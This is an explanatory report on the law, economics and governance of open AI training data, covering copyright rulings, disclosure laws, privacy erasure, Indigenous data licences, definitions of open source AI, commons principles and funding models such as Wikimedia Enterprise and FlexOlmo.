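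Kneschke then appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. At the hearing in September 2026, his lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption isn't data mining, because mining means analysing large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a model example of data mining, because the comparison produces new information about whether the two match. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that the presiding judge confirmed that each download was a copy but left open whether the law allowed it. The court is due to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), though it may first send questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

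How much text European developers can use depends heavily on what counts as machine-readable. The audit by Longpre and colleagues found that far more text comes from sites whose written terms limit crawling or AI use than from sites that bar AI crawlers in robots.txt. If a sentence in a site's terms counted as machine-readable, European developers could lose access to much of that text. The appeal court's ruling concerned a download from 2021, and the argument that software can't understand such a sentence gets weaker as language models improve.

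In the Court of Justice's first case on generative AI, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the court in November not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles and the publisher's special right covers only online uses. Szpunar discussed training anyway and, according to dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026), concluded that Article 4 generally permits it. The judges don't have to follow this advice, though they often do.

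Szpunar would limit the permission to lawful sources. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) explains that this excludes obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. Alsup made a similar distinction for different reasons. A developer who used Books3 would therefore have a weak defence in Europe and an uncertain one in the United States, where Chhabria did not treat piracy as decisive.

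Szpunar was more critical of chatbots that fetch news articles to answer a question. Anyone can repeat facts, but an answer may infringe a publisher's rights if it follows the article's wording so closely that users no longer need to open the original. A chatbot that answers from openly licensed official statistics avoids this problem.

### Training on a text and republishing it

The rulings on training mostly concern copies that a company keeps to itself. Publishing a dataset makes the text available to everyone, which is a different act under copyright law. Europe's two text and data mining exceptions allow copying for analysis, and researchers may keep their copies to check results, but neither exception gives a general right to publish them. German law lets researchers share copies with a limited group for joint research, but this does not cover offering them as an open download.

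Two earlier American cases show a similar difference. In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan whole books for a search engine that displayed only short snippets. In 2024 the same court ruled against the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that had lent full scans of books online, because readers could use the scans in place of the publishers' e-books. A downloadable corpus of novels looks more like the Internet Archive's service than Google's, even if most people who download it only want to train models. The argument that a copy replaces the original is weaker for a cleaned-up blog post, which readers could already see for free.

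Publishing a corpus also makes it easier to challenge legally, because copyright owners can see what it contains. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can send a notice to whoever hosts a file, and the host can avoid liability by removing it promptly. Kandpal and colleagues mention that such notices have led to the removal of datasets including the Pile. Authors could also search the titles in Books3 and find their own books, which gave them grounds to sue.

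Copyright damages could be large for a small organisation. In most cases, American courts can award at least $750 for each work if the owner registered it in time. If a tenth of the 195,000 books in Books3 met that condition, the minimum would be about $14.6 million. Baack and colleagues point out that many open projects are loose groups of volunteers with no legal entity to take responsibility or limit each contributor's liability. Bloggers rarely register their posts, so a corpus of ordinary web pages carries less of this risk.

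Baack and colleagues report that developers commonly cite the threat of litigation as a reason for disclosing less about their training data. The law thus gives developers a motive to hide information that outsiders need to check a model. Secrecy protects them only partly, because plaintiffs can use a lawsuit to force a company to reveal what it copied, as the Anthropic case showed, and researchers can sometimes infer that a model was trained on a book.

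A project can reduce the risk by limiting what it includes or what it distributes. The Common Pile contains only text that its builders believe anyone may republish. LAION distributes links, and Google first released C4 as instructions for rebuilding it. But links stop working and websites change, so two people who follow the same instructions a year apart will get different corpora.

### What developers must disclose

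New disclosure laws slightly reduce the advantage of secrecy. The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 both require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not the data itself.

| | EU AI Act, Article 53 | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use, if released or substantially changed since January 2022 |
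| Start date | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for older ones | 1 January 2026 |
| Main contents | Major datasets, the most heavily scraped websites, and other kinds of sources | Sources or owners, approximate size, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026 | No penalty in the law itself, though officials could use the state's general law on unfair business practices |

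Under the European Commission's template, a developer must list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A small company only has to list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large developer scraped 10 million domains, its list would have a million entries. The gardener could probably find the blogging site on that list but couldn't tell whether the apple post was in the corpus. The Act also requires developers to have a policy for respecting Article 4 opt-outs, even when they release the model under an open-source licence.

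In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which includes a promise to obey robots.txt. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it. The Apertus team published the EU summary of its training data together with its model. Open projects should find compliance easier because they have nothing to conceal, but they still have to describe their data, and Islam and Zaman found that even fully open releases often do this poorly.

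In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop California's AB 2013, arguing that the law violates the US Constitution by taking away trade secrets and compelling speech. A July 2026 PYMNTS article still described the law as having taken effect. The statute requires only a "high-level summary", so a company can comply with a page of generalities. That makes the trade secret claim harder to believe, but it also limits how much anyone will learn.

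### Personal data that nobody can recall

Copyright licences can't solve the privacy problem raised by disclosing the neighbour's stroke. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data even when it is already on a public website, and it gives health information extra protection. One exception covers facts that people have plainly made public about themselves, but here it was the gardener who disclosed the stroke.

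The GDPR and the Open Definition conflict over the reuse of personal data. Under the GDPR, an organisation has to collect personal data for specified purposes and generally may not reuse it for incompatible ones. The Open Definition requires open data to be available to anyone for any purpose, so a compiler who publishes a person's name under an open licence can't know how others will use it. The GDPR relaxes some rules for research, but an open dataset will also reach people who aren't doing research.

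The neighbour may ask the compiler to erase the sentence. If the compiler agrees, it can remove the page from the next version, and the GDPR requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data. It usually doesn't know who they are, and it can't recall their copies, as LAION found. Users of The Stack, a collection of source code, are asked to switch to the newest version so that removals take effect, but this relies on their cooperation.

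Removals also conflict with reproducibility. Baack and colleagues observe that letting individuals opt out at any time contradicts keeping one verifiably identical dataset. To replay a training run like OPEN-1B's, an auditor would need any deleted pages. A trusted archive could keep the original dataset for auditors while the public gets the corrected version, but then the exact training data would no longer be open.

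Deleting a web page doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Regulators have to consider how easily someone could extract the data. California's main privacy law restricts the use of web text less because it excludes much publicly available information.

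The safest time to protect people mentioned in a dataset is before publication. Filters can remove email addresses and identity numbers fairly easily because these follow patterns. Sentences about a named person's illness have no such pattern, and a filter strict enough to catch them all would also delete a lot of biography and news.

### Claims that belong to a community

A community may object to a dataset it never agreed to, even if each contributor consented. A speaker of a small language can license a recording of their own voice, but the recording may include a story that the community regards as shared, and a company could use many such recordings to build products in the language and sell them back to its speakers.

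The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The earlier FAIR principles ask scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The alliance meant CARE to complement them by covering who makes decisions about a dataset and who benefits from it.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, put similar ideas into a licence. In 2018 it invited people to record themselves reading in te reo Māori, and about 2,500 contributors supplied some 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori concept of guardianship, the broadcaster is the data's guardian rather than its owner. Outsiders have to ask permission, and any benefit should go to Māori.

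The licence fails the Open Definition because it restricts who may use the data and for what purposes. Te Hiku argues that many Indigenous people lack the money and computers to profit from open technology, so equal legal access would mostly help large companies. This is a fair challenge to the economic argument for open data, which is based on the total benefit and ignores how it is shared.

Guardianship also makes data harder to use. A student with a good idea has to apply and wait, and a developer combining a hundred datasets can't easily negotiate with a hundred guardians. And somebody has to decide who speaks for a community whose members disagree. A broadcaster with long-standing ties to its contributors can answer that question more convincingly than someone who scraped data in the same language from the web.

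### Must open source AI include its data?

A model can be called open source even if some of its training data can't be published, according to the October 2024 definition of open source AI from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The developer must release the code and parameters under open terms, but need only describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system" (quoted in Baack et al.). The description must cover any data that can't be shared and list where to get the rest, including data that costs money.

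The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed initiative that keeps a register of open technology, has asked for more than OSI's definition does. Its standard requires open licences for an AI system's training data, code and model. It also requires evidence that a project protects privacy, obeys applicable laws and avoids harm. OSI's definition doesn't include these last three conditions, which is usual for open-source software.

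| | OSI's definition | Digital Public Goods Alliance's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Code and parameters | Open | Open |
| Training data | Detailed description | Openly licensed |
| Privacy and avoiding harm | Not a condition | Required |
| Model trained on confidential patient records | Can qualify | Can't qualify |
| Model trained only on the Common Pile | Can qualify | Can meet the data rule |

OSI's supporters argue that a stricter rule would exclude useful models for no good reason. A hospital that trained a model to detect cancer could release everything except its patients' scans, and other hospitals could still run, study and adapt the model. Laws also differ, so one developer may be allowed to publish a text that another could not legally share. Few models of competitive size would meet a rule requiring open data, since even Olmo's published corpora consist largely of unlicensed web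 pages.

Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, reply that data is to a model roughly what source code is to a program. Without the data, nobody can rebuild the model or fully study why it behaves as it does. A company could also label its data unshareable for commercial reasons and still claim the prestige of open source. OSI's requirement for a detailed description of the data limits this abuse, and models like Llama don't meet it. But judging whether a description is detailed enough is harder than checking whether a file is available.

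Soofi S was trained on newspaper archives that its team can't share. It could meet OSI's data rule if the team described those archives well, but it would fail the alliance's rule, as would any model trained on ordinary web pages without licences.

Which rule is better depends on what a user wants to do. Someone adapting a model to a new task can usually start from its parameters, without the original corpus. Finding the documents from which a model learned a hidden trigger phrase requires the corpus itself rather than a description of it, but the user only needs permission to search the documents, not an open licence to them.

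## Who gains from open data, who should pay and who should govern it?

A licence lets people use a dataset, but it doesn't fund the dataset's upkeep or give everyone the computing power to use it. In theory, data is worth most when many organisations use it, yet companies have reason to keep it from competitors. Open data avoids that problem. Whether it also helps newcomers catch up depends largely on what the biggest companies already have. Donors and public research grants still pay for most of the upkeep of the best-known collections, and AI companies pay for little of it.

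### Why companies keep useful data to themselves

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, model an economy in which every sale generates data. When someone drives a car, for example, its maker can record the trip and use the record to improve its self-driving software. Rival carmakers could learn from the same record without using it up. A firm's output in the model is

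Y = D^η × L,

where L is its labour, D is the data it can use, and η measures how much data matters. Jones and Tonetti set η at 0.06, based on a guess that data accounts for about 5% of the economy. Doubling a firm's data then raises its output by only 4%.

But sharing can multiply a firm's data many thousands of times. The example economy has about 100,000 firms, and in the best arrangement each can use 56% of the others' data. Each firm then has roughly 56,000 times as much useful data per unit of output as under a ban on sharing. Raising 56,000 to the power of 0.06 gives 1.9. Higher output also generates more data, so consumption is about twice as high as under the ban.

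People also lose privacy when their data is shared. In the model, sharing all their data with every firm is equivalent to losing 10% of their consumption. Selling data also makes a firm easier for a rival to replace, and a firm that sold all its data could expect to survive for only about five years. Society loses little when this happens because the new firm makes the same product, but the old firm's shareholders lose their investment. Firms therefore sell less data than would be best for everyone.

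| Who controls the data | Share of data that other firms can use | Consumption, compared with the optimum | Welfare, including privacy and growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 13% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Nobody may sell it | 0% | 49% | 39.6% |

Consumers come close to the optimum because they care about their own privacy but not about which firm survives, so they sell their data to many firms. In this model, having some sharing matters much more than having the ideal amount. Cutting sharing from 56% to 13% lowers consumption by a tenth, while cutting it from 13% to zero lowers consumption by another two-fifths, as the table shows.

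Jones and Tonetti present these figures as an illustration rather than an estimate for the real economy. They also varied the strength of privacy concerns and of the threat from rivals. With η at 0.06, consumer ownership was better than firm ownership by about 5% on average, and never more than 0.2% worse. But they assume that consumers can't promise to sell their data to only one firm. If a carmaker could buy exclusive rights from its customers, it could hoard the data as before.

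Individuals could hardly negotiate with every AI company, so consumer ownership of data would probably require organisations that bargain for them. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, thinks the time for such "data unions" might have come, but admits that data collectives have long been "tomorrow's next big thing".

The model supports wide use of data, which is not quite the same as open data. In the model, consumers sell their data instead of giving it away. The data is also a free by-product of sales, whereas somebody has to write an encyclopedia or clean a web archive. Finally, the model assumes that every firm benefits equally from data, which critics of open data dispute.

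### Does open data help newcomers or incumbents?

In a shorter essay, Jones and Tonetti argue that if Tesla's customers could sell their driving data to other companies, it would be easier to start a self-driving car business. The satellite images discussed earlier similarly made it easier for new companies to enter gold exploration. In AI, public corpora let the Soofi S team build a model that nearly matched open-weight models from much larger companies on general tests.

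Open sharing can challenge concentrated power, but Tarkowski and Warso emphasise that it can also strengthen that power, because companies with more money, computers and customers can do more with a free resource. They call this the Paradox of Open. Garrido-Merchán adds that these companies tend to contribute least to maintaining the resource. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes a measurement of how much different companies gain.

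Whether open data narrows an incumbent's lead depends on what data the incumbent already has. Suppose a newcomer has enough compute for 10²³ training operations and an incumbent has enough for 10²⁶, and a new open corpus makes training four times as efficient as ordinary text does. If both had been using ordinary text, both gain fourfold and the incumbent keeps its thousandfold lead. If the incumbent already had an equally good private corpus, only the newcomer gains, and the lead shrinks to 250-fold. If the incumbent has private data that makes the open corpus more useful, its lead could grow.

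Open data helps competition most when it reproduces something the incumbents already have. Common Crawl does this, because several of the largest companies run their own crawlers. Open tasks for reinforcement learning would too, since the leading laboratories have already bought or built large private collections. A newly digitised archive that no company holds would help everyone, but it would probably help the companies with the most compute more than others. It may still be worth having, because the people who use those companies' models would also benefit.

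There is little direct evidence about who uses open corpora. People can download most of them anonymously, and a download count doesn't show whether someone trained a model or never opened the files. Common Crawl's wide use in training language models shows that developers rely on it, but not which of them gained most. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025) calls on the makers of both datasets to publish information about reuse, especially the kinds of models people build with them.

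Paying customers are easier to identify. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid service for heavy users, lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners, and Constellation Research's *Wikimedia Enterprise adds more LLM providers* (2026) also lists Google. These names are a poor guide to Wikipedia's users as a whole, because a small laboratory can download the text for free and has no reason to pay.

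### Ostrom's principles applied to datasets

Elinor Ostrom identified eight features that long-lasting commons tended to share. Garrido-Merchán applies them to AI. The table compares how they might work in a fishery and for a dataset that anyone can download:

| Principle | In a fishery | For an open dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only certain boats may fish in a certain bay | The contents are clear, but anyone can be a user |
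| Fair rules for taking and contributing | Those who catch more pay more | Heavy users usually pay nothing |
| Members help make the rules | Boat owners vote on the season | Contributors can vote, but downloaders rarely take part |
| Monitoring | Crews see what others catch | The host sees downloads but not later uses |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning, then a fine, then a ban | Sanctions can't reach copies people already have |
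| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A local meeting | A removal request to the host |
| Freedom to organise | The state accepts the fishery's rules | The law recognises foundations, trusts and cooperatives |
| Smaller groups within larger ones | Each harbour belongs to a regional council | Each language group manages its part of a collection |

Open datasets are weakest on boundaries, monitoring and sanctions. These weaknesses matter less than they would in a fishery, where overfishing destroys the stock, because copying a dataset leaves the original intact. The exceptions are datasets that contain private or dangerous material, since a single copy can do lasting harm.

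Ostrom's principles are more useful for things that can run out, such as server capacity, money and contributors' goodwill. According to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation is slowing down certain scrapers. It could ask a persistent scraper to buy access and block it if it refused, which would be a graduated sanction. A host can also refuse to give a rule-breaker the next edition, which would be a serious penalty for current news but a weak one for nineteenth-century novels.

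Because copies are permanent, they can also keep a dataset available after its owner removes it, though nobody may be updating them. The *Public Data Project* at Harvard's Library Innovation Lab grew out of an effort to copy 311,000 datasets from Data.gov, the US government's data portal, between November 2024 and January 2025.

Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy combines the eight principles with five resources that people can share: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including benchmarks) and energy. Garrido-Merchán rates institutions for sharing data as the most developed overall and sanctions as weak for all five resources. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, which the paper calls "a map, not a measurement".

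The taxonomy's main claim is that an institution sharing only one of the five resources is fragile. A company might release a model's weights but keep the data and computers needed to build a rival. Common Crawl shares mainly data and has survived since 2007, so such an institution can last. But it hasn't stopped companies from using its archive to build closed models, which is the kind of weakness Garrido-Merchán means.

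Tarkowski and Warso propose six principles written specifically for AI datasets:

1. Share as much as possible, with the restrictions that are necessary.
2. Document where the data came from and how people processed it.
3. Respect the choices of the people who created the data or appear in it.
4. Protect the commons, including by returning some of the value it creates.
5. Maintain the quality of the data.
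6. Establish trusted institutions and involve the community.

This list covers documentation and quality, which the fisheries Ostrom studied needed less, but it has no equivalent of graduated sanctions. It also allows gated access. For example, the Finnish authority Findata gives researchers permits to study health records inside a secure system.

### Five ways of running a shared collection

| Collection or programme | Who pays | Who gets access | Who decides | Results so far |
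|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Mainly its founder's family foundation | Anyone | A board that the founder chairs | 2.16 billion pages in the October 2026 release |
| Institutional Books | Harvard's data initiative, with gifts from Microsoft and OpenAI | People who give contact details and accept non-commercial terms | Harvard's initiative | Almost 1 million books, or 242 billion tokens |
| Mozilla Data Collective | Mozilla Foundation, and later a fee on sales | Each dataset's owner chooses | Each dataset's owner | Hundreds of datasets in over 300 languages |
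| Wikimedia Enterprise | Companies that want a faster, more reliable service | Customers, while everyone keeps the free version | Wikimedia Foundation | $8.3 million in revenue in 2024–25 |
| European common data spaces | Public funds and participants | Varies by data space | EU bodies and participants | Limited success after five years |

Common Crawl is the most open of the five and depends most on one donor. Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, a summary of US tax filings, lists $2.0 million in grants from 2020 to 2024, including $1.9 million from the Elbaz Family Foundation. These grants average $400,000 a year, which couldn't support today's staff of about 18, so either the list is incomplete or the budget has since grown. Filings by grant-making foundations would also miss direct gifts from companies. Common Crawl says that some AI companies have donated, but that these donations cover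 only a small fraction of its needs.

Harvard sets stricter terms for its Institutional Books collection, which users may not redistribute or use commercially. Open Future defends these limits because they let Harvard get to know its users and negotiate with large laboratories before they exploit the collection. But the limits could seriously harm competition. The scans came from the Google Books project, so Google presumably has its own copies, and the limits may hold back its smaller commercial rivals more than Google itself.

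Mozilla Data Collective lets communities choose their own terms, from a fully open licence to paid or research-only access. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created, shared* (2025) explains that owners keep the full price of their data and buyers pay the platform an extra 5%. If a community charged $10,000 for a set of recordings, the buyer would pay $10,500 and the platform would keep $500.

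SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026) reports that the Mozilla Foundation initially committed $10 million. With a 5% fee, the platform would need $200 million in sales to earn that much. In June 2026 its payment system was still in development, so it's too early to tell whether enough buyers will come.

Evidence of demand is stronger for Wikimedia Enterprise. Its revenue more than doubled to $8.3 million in 2024–25, and it reported 13 customers at the end of that year, including some on trial and some paying in kind. It later described itself as self-sustaining and profitable. But its revenue was only 4% of the Wikimedia Foundation's total, and most of the rest came from donations. The foundation has not disclosed the financial terms of its newer deals (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Wikipedia Monetizes AI Access as Big Tech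 Scales Data Use*), so outsiders can't tell whether each company covers the costs it causes.

### What governments are building

Several governments want to make public data easier to use for AI. Britain's Labour Party promised a National Data Library in its 2024 election manifesto. In November 2025 a US executive order launched the Genesis Mission and directed the Department of Energy to connect federal scientific datasets with supercomputers. A national data library isn't necessarily open, because it may admit only approved users or keep sensitive records in a secure system.

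The US National AI Research Resource offers researchers computing power and data. Garrido-Merchán notes that officials decide who qualifies and how much they get, so its users don't govern it in Ostrom's sense. Having officials ration access may be reasonable for computers, since one researcher's use leaves less for others, but it is harder to justify for data that everyone could copy.

The European Commission plans Data Labs that would combine data from different sources and check its quality. They would work with AI Factories, which give European developers access to public supercomputers. In *A data pathway to building public AI*, Tarkowski supports the idea but says that the plans need more detail and that the existing common data spaces have not fully achieved their goals.

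Tarkowski also argues that Europe should build a leading open-source model, whose developers would be the main users of the shared data. Otherwise large companies would get most of the benefit, or governments would have to restrict access so heavily that the data lost much of its public value. The proposal addresses the shortage of compute that prevents small developers from using open data fully. But it would cost governments much more than publishing datasets, and they would have to keep paying as better models appeared.

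In September 2026 the Open Data Institute (ODI) and the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data launched Data Foundations for AI, a programme to help governments with the standards, systems and skills they need to manage data. The ODI's *The infrastructure we can’t afford to overlook in the race for AI* reports that people at the launch wanted citizens to have more say over how governments share data. The ODI agrees, but warns against letting consultation hold up every decision, since communities often disagree among themselves.

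### Getting users to pay

Public grants deal with free riding most directly, because taxpayers fund the data and everyone can use it. Funders can also require researchers to deposit their results, and the Protein Data Bank's success suggests they should. But a new government can cut the budget. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *A Call to Treat Open Knowledge as Critical Infrastructure* (2026), published with the Wikimedia Foundation's support, asks governments and other funders to invest in open knowledge as "critical digital infrastructure". If funders accepted that description, they might find it harder to fund maintenance as a series of short projects.

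A consortium shares the cost among organisations that expect to benefit. Common Crawl (2026) describes joining Project Tapestry, an effort led by the AI Alliance and the AI researcher Yann LeCun to build open-source models that countries and institutions could adapt to their own languages and laws. About 50 people attended its founding workshop in Paris in May 2026. If a consortium publishes its data, outsiders can use it without paying, so members must value the project enough to pay anyway. If it limits the data to members, it gets more contributions, but the data becomes a club good rather than a public good.

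Selling high-volume access keeps the underlying data fully open. Revenue is limited, because a customer that finds the price too high can download the free version and process it in-house. Wikimedia's experience suggests that such sales can pay for the service and help with other costs, but not replace donations.

A legislature could raise more money for open datasets by charging large AI developers a small share of their revenue. A levy of 0.1% on $100 billion of revenue would bring in $100 million a year, about 12 times what Wikimedia Enterprise earned. Companies couldn't opt out, and nobody would need to restrict the data. But lawmakers would have to decide which companies count as AI developers and which datasets deserve support, and publishers would probably want the money for themselves.

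Reciprocity terms require users to give something back. For example, share-alike licences such as CC BY-SA, which the Open Definition allows, require people to share adapted works on the same terms. Tarkowski and Warso warn that these conditions may not apply to a model trained on the data, so a company could still keep its model closed.

Stricter terms trade openness for bargaining power. Meesum Alam worked with communities in Pakistan to collect voice data for 39 at-risk languages. According to *Can data collectives help strengthen vulnerable cultures in the face of AI?*, they made the data free for research and non-commercial use but required companies to negotiate, which Meta did. The communities could set conditions because companies had few other sources for those languages. The article also warns that a company may leave a language out instead, so its speakers have to use models that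 don't work in their language.

### Training on data without publishing it

Some owners can't or won't publish their data under any of these arrangements. A hospital can't release its patients' records, and a newspaper that gave away its archive would lose the income from licensing it. *FlexOlmo* (2025), which involved researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, offers a way to use such data without its owners handing it over.

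FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a model made up of smaller networks called experts and a router that selects which of them process each piece of text. Each data owner trains an expert on its own data and shares only the resulting parameters. Developers then combine the experts without training them together. If an owner withdraws permission, the developers can remove its expert without retraining the rest. Federated learning also lets owners train without sharing their data, but they have to train a single model together, exchanging updates throughout.

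The team tested models with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks. The combined model scored 10.1% higher on average than earlier methods of merging separately trained models. It also outperformed an ordinary mixture of experts trained with the same amount of compute and no restrictions on data. So keeping the datasets apart didn't make the model worse in these tests, though much larger models might behave differently.

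In Jones and Tonetti's terms, this method lets more organisations benefit from data that its owner would otherwise hoard. The data remains closed, so outsiders can't search it for leaked test questions or planted text, and other developers can't use it to train a model of their own design. Yet it may not stay completely private, since large models can memorise parts of their training data. Withdrawal works only if the model's operator cooperates, and if the weights are public, anyone who has already downloaded them can keep using the expert.
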